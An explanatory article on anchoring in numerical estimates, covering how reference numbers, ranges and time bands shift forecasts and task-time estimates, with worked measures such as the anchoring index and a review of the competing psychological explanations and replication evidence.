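# How reference numbers and time bands shift forecasts and task-time estimates

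## What an anchor is and how its pull is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions, and have since found it in price estimates, court sentences and negotiations. It can also affect estimates of how long work will take. Suppose a manager wants to know how many hours an experienced programmer would need to move a small company's customer records from one database to another. She randomly assigns programmers to two large groups and gives both the same job description. The first group's form includes a reference figure of 2 hours, and the second group's form includes one of 20 hours. The median estimate is 6 hours in the first group and 9 hours in the second. Only the reference figure or chance can explain the gap.

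The 2 and the 20 are anchors, numbers that someone considers before making an estimate and toward which the estimate may shift. Each programmer's answer is a point estimate, a single number given as the best guess. If the question had been about a future event, such as the date the move will be finished, the answers would also be judgemental forecasts, which a person (or a model) makes by judgement rather than with a statistical formula. Forms often include more than one number. A reference range is a low and a high value that the estimator sees as context or as limits, for instance "similar jobs took 3 to 12 hours". A time band is one of a fixed set of duration intervals, such as 2 to 4 hours, into which people sort tasks.

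Researchers who forecast AI progress often track it in human hours. Human task time is how long a specified kind of person, working without AI, needs to complete a task. The time horizon of an AI system is the human task time at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours. The doubling time is how long the time horizon of the best systems takes to double. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and times them, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that it relies on expert estimates for some tasks. An anchor can shift these estimates more easily than it can shift a timed result, and the same is true of estimates from a model estimator, which is a language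 model asked to state a task's human task time.

### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate several percentages, including the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

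(These are medians in the original paper. Some later accounts give them as means, including Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter on the subject. A few wild answers can move a mean a long way and hardly touch a median, so it is worth keeping the two apart.)

A number in a question might be a hint, and someone who follows a hint is not obviously making a mistake. Mussweiler and colleagues explain that experimenters present the number as random, as with the wheel, to make it seem less informative. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, includes a more recent version of the question without this precaution. Participants said whether there are more or fewer than 65 (for others, 12) African countries in the United Nations, and then estimated how many there are. The mean estimates were 48.2 for those given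 65 and 26.4 for those given 12. The gap is again large, but some of it could come from people who took the number as a clue.

An anchor can also come from an estimator's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same factors in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending list and 512 for the ascending one, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently anchored on the product of the first few factors, which was all they had time to multiply and is much higher in the descending list. Similarly, someone estimating a task time with no reference figure on the form may still anchor on, for example, the time the first step would take.

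### The anchoring index

A gap of 20 percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the anchors were. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) describes a method that takes this distance into account. A calibration group first estimates every quantity without an anchor. The researchers then use the 15th percentile of that group's answers as the low anchor and the 85th as the high anchor. Other participants judge whether the true value is above or below one of these anchors and then give an estimate. Because the anchors are percentiles of unanchored estimates, an anchor for the length of a river is about as extreme as one for the population of a city, so the researchers can pool results across questions. The study used 15 quantities and 156 students at Berkeley.

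The anchoring index is the gap between the two groups' medians divided by the gap between the anchors:

$$\text{AI} = \frac{\text{median (high anchor)} - \text{median (low anchor)}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference to the medians and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone repeated the number they were given. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36.

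With a calibration group, one can also compute the index for each anchor separately, by dividing the anchored median's shift from the unanchored median by the anchor's distance from the unanchored median. For example, when Jacowitz and Kahneman asked for the length of the Mississippi, people with no anchor gave a median estimate of 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among those who first considered 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who first considered 2,000. The index is 500/730 = 0.68 for the low anchor, 700/1,200 = 0.58 for the high anchor, and 1,200/1,930 = 0.62 for the two together.

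The index works only if the baseline is what people would have answered unaided. In the pre-survey for *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, people found it hard to estimate how common foodborne illness was without any information, so the researchers used an official prevalence figure in place of the control group's median. An index computed that way combines the movement toward the anchor with whatever error people would have made anyway.

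The index also depends on how extreme the anchors are. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) ran an experiment inside a mobile forecasting game and found that the gap between groups grew as the anchors moved further apart, but by less and less. Anchors that are very far apart can therefore give a lower index than moderate ones, even with the same people and question, which is a good reason to fix the anchors at set percentiles.

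Some studies instead report a standardised difference, which is the gap between groups divided by the spread of individual answers. This figure can rise because individual answers vary less, even if the anchor moved people no further, so it cannot replace the index.

### Durations and logarithms

Plain differences work well enough for percentages, which have a fixed scale from 0 to 100. They work less well for durations, because the tasks in a single study may take anywhere from a few minutes to several days, and errors tend to matter as ratios. An estimate of 2 hours for a 1-hour job and an estimate of 40 hours for a 20-hour job are both too high by a factor of two, but in hours the second error is twenty times as large. Averaging errors in hours over many tasks would therefore mostly describe the longest ones.

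Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so that every doubling counts the same. They also match the way AI researchers handle these data. METR combines the times of successful human attempts with a geometric mean, which amounts to averaging their logarithms, and a doubling time is a statement about ratios to begin with. The logarithmic form of the index is

$$\text{AI}_{\log} = \frac{\ln(\text{median, high anchor} \,/\, \text{median, low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor} \,/\, \text{low anchor})}$$

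The invented programmers had anchors of 2 and 20 hours and median answers of 6 and 9 hours, so this measure is ln(9/6) / ln(20/2) = 0.405 / 2.303 = 0.18. The anchors differ by a factor of 10 and the median answers by a factor of 1.5. Any logarithm base gives the same result because the base cancels.

Not everyone accepts the transformation. The study of foodborne illness observes that most research on anchors supplied by an experimenter takes logarithms first, and objects that this alters the original data and distorts the result. The choice of scale certainly can change a conclusion. These are the Mississippi figures worked out both ways:

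| Scale | Low anchor | High anchor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Logarithm of miles | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The low anchor had the stronger effect when measured in miles, but the high anchor did when measured in logarithms. A drop from 800 to 300 miles covers 500 of the 730 miles between 800 and the low anchor of 70, but 300 is still more than four times 70. The objection has some merit as a warning against switching scales without saying so. It is a much weaker argument for plain units, because they are also a choice of scale, and a poor one for task times.

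### The index as a weight

The index describes two groups, so describing a single estimate requires a model of how the anchor affects it. The simplest is a weighted average. In *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, Choplin and Tawney (2010) borrow one from earlier work on how people combine impressions, in which the estimate equals w times the anchor plus (1 − w) times the value the person would have given without the anchor. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the pull of the anchor.

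Researchers cannot observe what someone who has seen an anchor would have estimated without it. Asking for a number beforehand does not help, since that number would influence the second. Choplin and Tawney addressed this problem in a study of 160 passengers on Chicago's elevated trains. Everyone first estimated the height of the Sears Tower without using a number, by marking it on a drawing between lines for the Empire State Building and the Petronas Towers. Half of them then judged whether the tower was taller or shorter than 1,367 feet before estimating its height in feet. The other half estimated the height in feet without making that comparison, and Choplin and Tawney used their answers to derive a formula for converting marks into feet. They then used the formula to calculate what each anchored passenger would probably have answered without the anchor. The best-fitting weight was 0.47.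 This figure comes from one building and one anchor, so it is less generally useful than the method.

When the quantity is a duration, the same model applies to logarithms. Write U for a person's unanchored estimate, A for the anchor and E for the estimate the person actually gives:

$$\ln E = (1 - w)\ln U + w \ln A$$

Suppose w is the same for everyone. Within a group that sees one anchor, the person with the median U then also has the median E, so the equation holds for the group medians as well. Random assignment gives the two groups the same median U, apart from chance. Subtract the low-anchor equation from the high-anchor one and the terms in U cancel:

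$$\ln E_{\text{high}} - \ln E_{\text{low}} = w\,(\ln A_{\text{high}} - \ln A_{\text{low}})$$

Dividing both sides by the bracket leaves the logarithmic anchoring index on the left and w on the right. Under this model, the programmers therefore gave the reference figure a weight of 0.18 and their own view a weight of 0.82.

Putting w = 0.18 back into either equation gives a median U of about 7.6 hours, which is the model's estimate of what they would have answered with no figure on the form. The manager could check this with a third group that sees no anchor. If that group's median were 6 hours, the low anchor would have had no effect and the high anchor would have produced the whole difference between the first two groups. A single w would then be the wrong description, because the index would be a kind of average of two different pulls. Much the same problem arises if some people ignore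 the anchor and others copy it.

### Bias and the use of information

Whether the programmers made a mistake depends on where the 2 and the 20 came from. Any movement toward them is an error if they came from a wheel of fortune, but if they were the recorded times of similar jobs, a programmer who disregarded them would be ignoring evidence. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes adjustment from an anchor and the paper's other two rules of thumb as "highly economical and usually effective", although they also lead to systematic errors.

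Many anchoring experiments fall between these cases. Mussweiler and colleagues describe one in which estate agents valued a house using a ten-page booklet. Some agents saw a listing price above the appraised value and others saw one below it (83,900 or 65,900 dollars, for example), and those who saw the higher price gave higher valuations. But listing prices usually carry information about what a house is worth. Agents who rely on them may be following a sound habit, which misled them here because the experimenters had changed the price.

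In Yasseri and Reher's game, most of the numbers were true and relevant. One question asked how long a flight from Toronto to Paris would take, and every player could see that it had taken 6 hours 36 minutes a week earlier. Players who unlocked a second hint saw either the longest time in a ten-day period, 6 hours 51 minutes, or the shortest, 6 hours 23 minutes. The flight took 7 hours 4 minutes, so moving up toward the high hint improved the forecast. Across all questions, some of which used an invented staff prediction as the hint, the mean index was 0.61. Yasseri and Reher interpreted this as irrational reliance on the hints. That may be right, since the longest flight in ten days is a poor guide to a typical one, but the experiment has no benchmark for how far a sensible player should have moved.

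For an idealised case there is such a benchmark. Suppose that a person's unaided estimate and the reference figure are both free of systematic error, and that their errors are independent. Let $s_U$ and $s_A$ be the typical sizes of the two errors, measured on logarithms. The weight on the reference figure that makes the expected squared error smallest is the standard one for combining two noisy measurements:

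$$w^* = \frac{s_U^2}{s_U^2 + s_A^2}$$

If programmers are typically off by a factor of two and the reference figure by a factor of four, $s_A$ is twice $s_U$ and the best weight is 1/5. The programmers' 0.18 would then be very close to the best weight. If the figure came from spinning a wheel, the best weight would be 0 and the whole 0.18 would be bias. The medians are the same in both cases, so we can't tell bias from sensible use of the figure unless we also know how reliable the figure was.

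With these assumptions, an estimate that gives the reference too much weight is still more accurate on average than one that ignores it, as long as the pull stays below twice the best weight. In this example, that limit is 0.4.

A reference figure that improves each person's estimate can still make the average worse when many people see the same figure. Averaging partly cancels people's own errors, but not the error in the shared figure. If 25 programmers with independent errors (a generous assumption) make estimates and someone averages the logarithms, the best weight on the shared figure falls from 0.2 for one programmer to about 0.01. At a pull of 0.18, the figure helps each programmer individually, but the average has roughly four times the expected squared error it would have had if nobody had seen the figure.

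## Why estimates move toward a number already seen

The pull w measures how far an estimate moves toward an anchor but does not explain why. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which suggest different ways to weaken the pull when collecting forecasts. If people stop thinking too early, more time or a reward for accuracy should weaken it. If they take the number as a hint, telling them that the number is arbitrary should help more. Several mechanisms can operate at once, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against the others.

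### Adjustment that stops too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and move away from it but stop too soon. Later researchers described this as a loop. The estimator checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, she moves up or down and checks the new value, and she repeats this until she finds a plausible one, which becomes her estimate.

People who are unsure find many values plausible, so the loop ends at the edge of their plausible range nearest the starting number. Suppose one of the programmers estimating the database job would accept anything from 5 to 12 hours, and would have answered 8 hours with no reference figure. Starting from 2 hours she stops at 5, and starting from 20 she stops at 12. If every programmer were like her, the logarithmic index would be ln(12/5) / ln(20/2) = 0.38. With a plausible range of only 7 to 9 hours, it would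 be 0.11. Reference figures should therefore shift estimates most among people who know least about the question.

People also perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones, which widens the range of estimates that seem plausible. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2022) ran 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Anchors shifted estimates further as the quantities grew, in tasks such as estimating hotel prices and the number of dots in a picture. Anchors may therefore shift estimates for longer tasks by more hours. The shift in the logarithm of the estimate need not grow, because if the plausible range for a 20-hour job is ten times as wide as the range for a 2-hour job, both ranges cover the same ratio.

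Anchors inside the plausible range are harder for this account. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, point to the study of estate agents, where all the listing prices were believable and still shifted the valuations. Taken literally, the loop should end at once with a believable anchor, and the estimator should simply repeat it. But Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, found that people almost never gave the anchor as their estimate. (Asking whether the answer is higher or lower than a number does rather suggest that it is not that number.)

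One response was to limit the adjustment account to anchors that people supply themselves. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, when the colonies declared independence, and count forward. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C and go down. Both know that their starting point is wrong, so they have a reason to adjust. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich asked people how they reached their answers, and people described adjusting only from anchors of this kind. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich concluded that such adjustments fall short because people stop once they reach a plausible value.

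Their case for treating supplied anchors differently rested largely on rewards. Paying people for accuracy moved them further from their own anchors, but decades of studies had found that it had little effect when an experimenter supplied the anchor. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, instead attributed the difference to uncertainty about which way to adjust. Someone asked whether a buffalo has more than 500,000 hairs might guess that it does and answer 520,000. If then offered money for accuracy, they might worry that they had gone the wrong way and move back toward the anchor. They wouldn't have that worry if they knew the answer was higher than the anchor.

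The researchers first checked whether people think this way. Students considered 1,200 miles, estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, and then said whether their answer was more likely too high or too low. Only 27% thought they had moved too little from the anchor. That share was 51% when the researchers had told them which side of 1,200 miles the answer lay on.

In their main experiment, Simmons and colleagues gave 249 students ten general-knowledge questions with anchors. Some students were told whether the answer was above or below the anchor, and others had to decide for themselves. For example, some read that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles, while others were asked whether it was. Some could also win $100 for the most accurate answers. The prize reduced the anchoring effect on all ten questions among students who were told the direction, but made no detectable difference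 among the others. Being told the direction also reduced anchoring by itself. The average anchoring index, computed from means, was 0.32 for students who were told the direction and 0.51 for the others.

People probably adjust from numbers that others supply. A forecaster who sees an obviously low reference value should move further from it when rewarded for accuracy. If the value is believable, as most values on forms would be, the reward may have no effect.

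If adjustment takes time, a deadline should also leave estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the loop as a formula to test this. Let s be the size of each step, p the time each step takes and n the number of steps the person would make if nobody hurried them. After time t the estimate has moved by

$$\text{adjustment}(t) = s \cdot \min\left(\lfloor t/p \rfloor,\ n\right)$$

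where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. Any deadline shorter than n × p cuts off some of the movement. Yet in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in all, time limits did not increase anchoring.

The river study is the weakest test of the four. Participants were asked to estimate the lengths of 30 rivers, and the group with a time limit took a median of 124 seconds, compared with 266 for the others. But most of the timed group reached only 12 to 17 rivers, while nearly everyone else finished all 30, so both groups spent roughly nine seconds on each river. They also reported about the same time pressure. Two of the other studies used unusual response formats, and anchors had little or no consistent effect in them, so a deadline had little to strengthen. The remaining study used standard questions with a time limit on each, and it found no effect of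 time either. A step of adjustment might take only a fraction of a second, in which case these limits would not have interrupted the process. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the model, though they still think some model of adjustment is the most promising approach.

The earlier evidence on self-supplied anchors has not replicated especially well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat experiments from Epley and Gilovich's 2006 paper, one that failed and one that had mixed results.

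### Recalling what fits the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler's explanation, called selective accessibility, places the cause earlier, in the comparison itself. To judge whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people consider the possibility that it is 3,000 miles long and look for knowledge that fits, perhaps by picturing the whole country from north to south. With an anchor of 200 miles, picturing Louisiana would be enough. When they are then asked for an estimate, the knowledge that fits the anchor comes to mind most easily, and they rely on it.

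A programmer who has seen a figure of 20 hours might think of duplicate records and failed imports, while one who has seen a figure of 2 hours might think of a ready-made conversion tool. Each would then estimate from one-sided considerations. This would happen with believable anchors too, and it would change the reasons a forecaster gives as well as the number, whereas the loop described earlier can change the number without changing the reasons.

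Strack and Mussweiler wanted to rule out a rival explanation, numeric priming, which holds that a number stays in memory and later comes to mind as a possible answer, whatever it was about. They asked some students whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is taller or shorter than 150 metres, and asked others the same question with 25 metres. Some students then estimated its height and others its width. Half of the participants answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. If numeric priming were the explanation, the number would shift width estimates as much as height estimates. The estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed.

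The study had 32 participants, eight in each condition, so the effect sizes are very uncertain. The result also doesn't favour selective accessibility over every alternative, because a student who took 150 metres as a clue to the gate's height would have had no reason to apply it to the width.

Grau and Bohner propose a variant in which people recall knowledge that fits their own answer to the comparison. Someone who has just decided that a river is shorter than 3,000 miles, for example, thinks of reasons why it is short. In two studies with 184 participants, anchoring appeared among people who gave unexpected answers, such as "higher" than the high anchor, and shrank or reversed among those who gave expected ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sorting people by their answers would produce much the same pattern even if the anchors had no influence. Anyone who says the answer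 is above the high anchor will then give a very high estimate.

Selective accessibility was once the standard explanation for the effect of supplied anchors, but support for it has weakened. Harris and colleagues published *Failures to Replicate a Key Result of the Selective Accessibility Theory of Anchoring* in 2019, and Röseler and colleagues treat the model as falsified. That verdict seems a little strong for the general idea that people recall one-sided evidence, but the model no longer appears to have a secure experimental basis.

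### Distorted scales and extreme answers

In 2012, Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how large other numbers seem, an effect they called scale distortion. A person might think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable weight for a giraffe. After considering 15 pounds, she may find 1,000 enormous and choose a smaller number, although her idea of the giraffe hasn't changed.

For task times, this would mean that a reference figure of 15 minutes makes "8 hours" sound like a very long job. The programmer would write down fewer hours without believing the work was any easier. If so, a time anchor should have much less effect on a question that isn't answered in hours, such as which of several familiar jobs is most like this one. Selective accessibility predicts an effect there too, because the anchor would have changed what the programmer had in mind about the job.

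Scale distortion should also fade as people use the scale for other things. Mussweiler and colleagues cite an experiment in which an anchor still affected estimates a week later. They use this result as evidence against numeric priming, since a week of phone numbers and prices should erase one number from memory, but it counts equally against scale distortion.

Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) suggested a simpler explanation in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*: people dislike giving answers that feel extreme, and an anchor makes answers far from it feel extreme. If so, any cue that makes a given adjustment seem large should make people less willing to make it, even if the cue is plainly irrelevant. They tested this in seven studies with 5,279 participants.

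In one of them, participants predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. Their predictions could differ from the expert's by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their own phone number, so they knew the limit was arbitrary. Of those who could move by up to 15 points, 57% moved by at least 6, compared with only 44% of those whose limit was 6. The payment rule gave people with the low limit more reason to move the full 6 points, because it rewarded the allowed answer closest to the truth, which was the limit itself whenever the true total was at or beyond it.

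The loop doesn't predict this result, because a limit of 15 points doesn't make a 6-point adjustment any more plausible. Scale distortion might predict it if people compared their answers with the highest number on offer. The next study therefore showed every participant the same row of numbers, up to 14 points either side of the expert prediction, and varied only how many of the numbers had a button. The difference remained, with 19% of participants moving at least 5 points when the limit was 5, compared with 39% when it was 14.

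The last study dropped the limits and let participants give any estimate they liked. They first said whether the number of hits in a baseball game would be within a certain distance of an expert prediction, with the distance again set by a phone digit. Their estimates were on average 2.82 hits from the prediction after they considered a distance of 1, and 4.03 hits from it after they considered a distance of 9.

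These results count against both the loop and scale distortion as complete explanations. It's less clear that they show a dislike of extremes, because ordinary anchoring on the size of the adjustment would give the same pattern. A person who has just considered a distance of 9 hits may anchor on that distance and adjust by more. In either case, a form that mentions how far jobs usually differ from the reference figure could affect how much forecasters adjust, even if the distance is made up.

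### Taking the number as a hint

People normally assume that a number in a question is relevant to the answer. If a manager asks whether a job will take more or less than 20 hours, a programmer may reasonably infer that the answer is near 20 and give an estimate close to it. Mussweiler and colleagues call this a conversational inference, and they accept that it may explain why relevant figures, such as the listing price of a house, affect estimates.

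If this account is right, a number's effect should depend on where it appears to come from. A figure from a project archive should shift estimates more than one from a spreadsheet error, and a number people know to be random shouldn't shift them at all. The wheel of fortune result contradicts that last prediction. Another study also contradicts the account, because people gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age after considering whether he lived to 140, which nobody could take for a serious suggestion.

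Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. The judges read case materials in which the prosecutor, played by a computer science student, demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. The higher demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer, an index of about 0.36. A student's opinion is a poor guide to the right sentence, but judges usually hear such demands from trained prosecutors, and their habit of listening to them could have carried over to the student.

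So inference can't be the whole explanation, although it probably matters more in ordinary forecasting than in the laboratory. Experimenters deliberately make anchors look meaningless, but the reference values on real forms usually come from someone who might know something, which gives forecasters another reason to move toward them.

### Stopping when more thought costs too much

As an alternative to the plausibility check, Lieder and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that people stop adjusting when the extra accuracy isn't worth further thought. When time is limited, the best strategy can leave some bias in place.

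In a simplified example, a programmer would settle on 8 hours if she thought about the job for long enough, but she starts from a reference figure of 2 hours, which is two doublings too low. Each round of thinking closes half of the remaining gap, measured in doublings, so the first four rounds would gain 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 doublings. If a round is worth the effort only when it gains at least a fifth of a doubling, she stops after three rounds, at 6.7 hours. Starting from 32 hours, she would stop at 9.5. In both cases 1/8 of the original gap remains, and this fraction is the pull. If each round took twice as much effort, she would stop after two rounds and the pull would rise to 1/4.

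She knows that another round would probably move her estimate further, but judges that it isn't worth the effort. According to Lieder and colleagues, the same model accounts for ten known findings about anchoring, including the uneven effect of rewards. It explains less well why anyone would start from a number on a wheel. A person with no better starting point might as well use that number, but most people have at least a vague idea of the answer.

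Researchers can test this explanation by making it harder to think for longer or by penalizing the time it takes, but so far the results conflict. Röseler and colleagues found that their own time limits made no difference, but they note that a later experiment by Lieder's group, which used an unusual task, found a stronger pull when taking time was heavily penalized. Evidence is also divided on cognitive load, which means keeping something else in mind while estimating. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, load increased anchoring. One of the replications on FORRT's list has the opposite conclusion in its title. If these demands on thinking do matter, forecasters who must make fifty estimates in an afternoon should stay closer to the reference values than those who make one.

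### Fifty years of results together

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, combines 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between the groups' means divided by the spread of individual answers, with a small correction for small samples. If the estimates in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group.

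A large g doesn't necessarily mean a large w. Suppose the standard deviation of estimates for a task corresponds to a factor of two. If g is calculated on the logarithms of the estimates, a g of 0.825 means the typical high-anchor estimate is about 1.8 times the typical low-anchor one. The pull, w, is then 0.25 if the anchors were a factor of 10 apart and 0.52 if they were a factor of 3 apart.

The effects also vary widely around the average. The I² statistic, the share of the variation among results that chance in sampling people can't explain, is 93.73%. If every comparison had 50 people per group, this would correspond to true effects with a standard deviation of about 0.8, nearly as large as the average. The narrow confidence interval describes only how precisely the studies estimate the average. The effect of a forecasting organisation's own form could plausibly be close to zero or twice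 the average.

Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, which inflates averages of this kind. The meta-analysis finds extensive publication bias but concludes that the effect remains large after correction. An earlier preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, used milder wording and described only a small reduction from the corrections. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing, so they can't establish the size of the effect on their own.

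Studies that offer rewards are also hard to compare with those that don't, because their questions, anchors and participants may differ. The *Metastudy* helps because it varied the conditions within a single preregistered experiment.

| Condition | *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* | *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor is random or a poor guide to the answer | Weaker or no effect | Weaker effect |
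| People receive help to resist the anchor | Weaker or no effect | Weaker effect |
| People receive a reward for accuracy | Weaker or no effect | Little or no difference |
| People know the direction of the answer | Weaker or no effect | Little or no difference |

The first row supports the view that people partly treat anchors as hints. The rows on rewards and direction give less support to Simmons and colleagues, but their central claim was about the two combined, which neither row tests. Both lines of work also found weaker anchoring among people who knew more about the subject, and when the anchor and the estimate were about different dimensions, as with the Brandenburg Gate.

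The *Metastudy* concludes that its results fit adjustment and noise best and selective accessibility less well. In the noise account, which Lee and Morewedge set out, something else must pull estimates toward the anchor, and uncertainty about the quantity determines how far they move. That combination currently seems the most defensible explanation. But the experiment also found larger effects from more extreme anchors, which the simplest version of the loop doesn't explain. In that version, the programmer who accepts anything from 5 to 12 hours should stop at 5 whether she starts from 2 hours or from 10 minutes. Either people tire before they reach the plausible range, or the anchor changes what they find plausible.

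### Which effects replicate

The basic effect has survived much stricter tests than most findings in social psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the first Many Labs project, in which 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in total, took part in the same experiments. These included four anchoring questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, such as one about the height of Mount Everest, which produced some of the largest and most consistent effects in the project. The researchers reported every result, so publication bias can't explain these effects.

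*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds weak or no effects for incidental numbers, which people merely come across. One early experiment, which Mussweiler and colleagues describe, did find an effect. Students who had copied out five pages of numbers around 4,500 gave higher estimates than students who had copied words when asked how many students at their university would get cancer. But Many Labs 2, a larger project from 2018, found that a number in a phone's name had practically no effect on forecasts of the phone's sales. Röseler and other colleagues also failed in two preregistered studies to reproduce an effect of numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice. A writer on Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, even asks whether incidental and subliminal anchoring belong with ordinary anchoring or with extrasensory perception.

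A page number or an unrelated price on the screen is unlikely to distort a forecast much. Showing a reference value for the quantity being forecast is much closer to the conditions in which the effect is reliable, especially if the form asks people to compare their answer with it.

### Whether some people anchor more than others

It would be useful to know which forecasters resist anchors, and many studies have looked for links between susceptibility to anchoring and intelligence, personality or enjoyment of careful thought. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most of the tasks used to measure susceptibility have very low reliability. A person whose estimates move far toward the anchor on some questions is hardly more likely than anyone else to show the same shift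 on others. Röseler and colleagues suspect that imprecise measurement is why earlier findings about who is most susceptible contradict one another.

Unreliable scores can also hide a real correlation. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If resistance to anchors truly correlated at 0.5 with a trait measured at a reliability of 0.8, and the anchoring scores had a reliability of only 0.1, the observed correlation would be about 0.14, which is too small for many studies to detect.

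Individual anchoring scores can be unreliable even when anchors strongly affect groups. If anchors affect everyone to a similar degree, the differences between scores are mostly noise from what each person happens to know about each question. This would fit the model with a single w for everybody but doesn't prove it, because the tasks may be too crude to detect real differences. Either way, a short anchoring test is a poor way to choose forecasters. Knowledge of the subject is a better guide, because people who know more about a question tend to move less toward the anchor.

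## What ranges and time bands do that a single number does not

Most of the anchoring experiments described above gave people a single number to consider. A range has two numbers that could act as anchors, and it also suggests how much the quantity usually varies. Time bands also limit the answers people can give.

### Ranges as anchors

*The Interval Anchoring Effect*, published in *Experimental Psychology*, compares single numbers with ranges in four experiments on quite different subjects. A single-number anchor might be a question about whether someone wants a computer that costs more or less than $1,000, and the matching range would be $800 to $1,200. Both kinds of anchor had highly significant effects in every experiment, and the difference between them was never significant. Ranges can therefore act as anchors, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two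 effects are equally strong. Answers to questions about buying a computer are also weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a forecast.

It's natural to suppose that each end of a range pulls on the estimate. The weighted average from earlier extends easily to a range with a low end L and a high end H:

$$\ln E = (1 - w_L - w_H)\ln U + w_L \ln L + w_H \ln H$$

If the two weights are equal, this is the same as a single anchor at $\sqrt{LH}$ with a pull of $w_L + w_H$, so the range from $800 to $1,200 would act like a single anchor of about $980. Comparing ranges with single numbers therefore can't show whether people respond to both ends or just to the middle. A better test would keep one end fixed and move the other. For example, a form for the database job could list the time for similar jobs as "3 to 12 hours" or "3 to 48 hours". The equivalent single anchors are 6 and 12 hours,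 so with a total pull of 0.18 the second form would produce estimates about 13% higher than the first.

People may also treat a range as a pair of limits on their answer. A programmer who would otherwise have said 20 hours would answer 12 on the first form, whereas the weighted average predicts about 16. One who would have said 7.6 hours wouldn't change their answer, because it is within the limits. Many answers at exactly 12 hours would suggest that people had read the range this way.

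### Bands as a guide to the usual answer

People can also learn from a list of bands what its author considers normal. Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack showed this in 1985 with a survey question about television, in *Response scales*. They asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day and gave them one of two sets of answers. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, list the results:

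| Low scale | Share | High scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

Both scales let people truthfully report whether they watch more than 2½ hours, but 37.5% said they did on the high scale, compared with 16.2% on the low one. The percentages imply groups of 64 and 68 people. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 36 percentage points.

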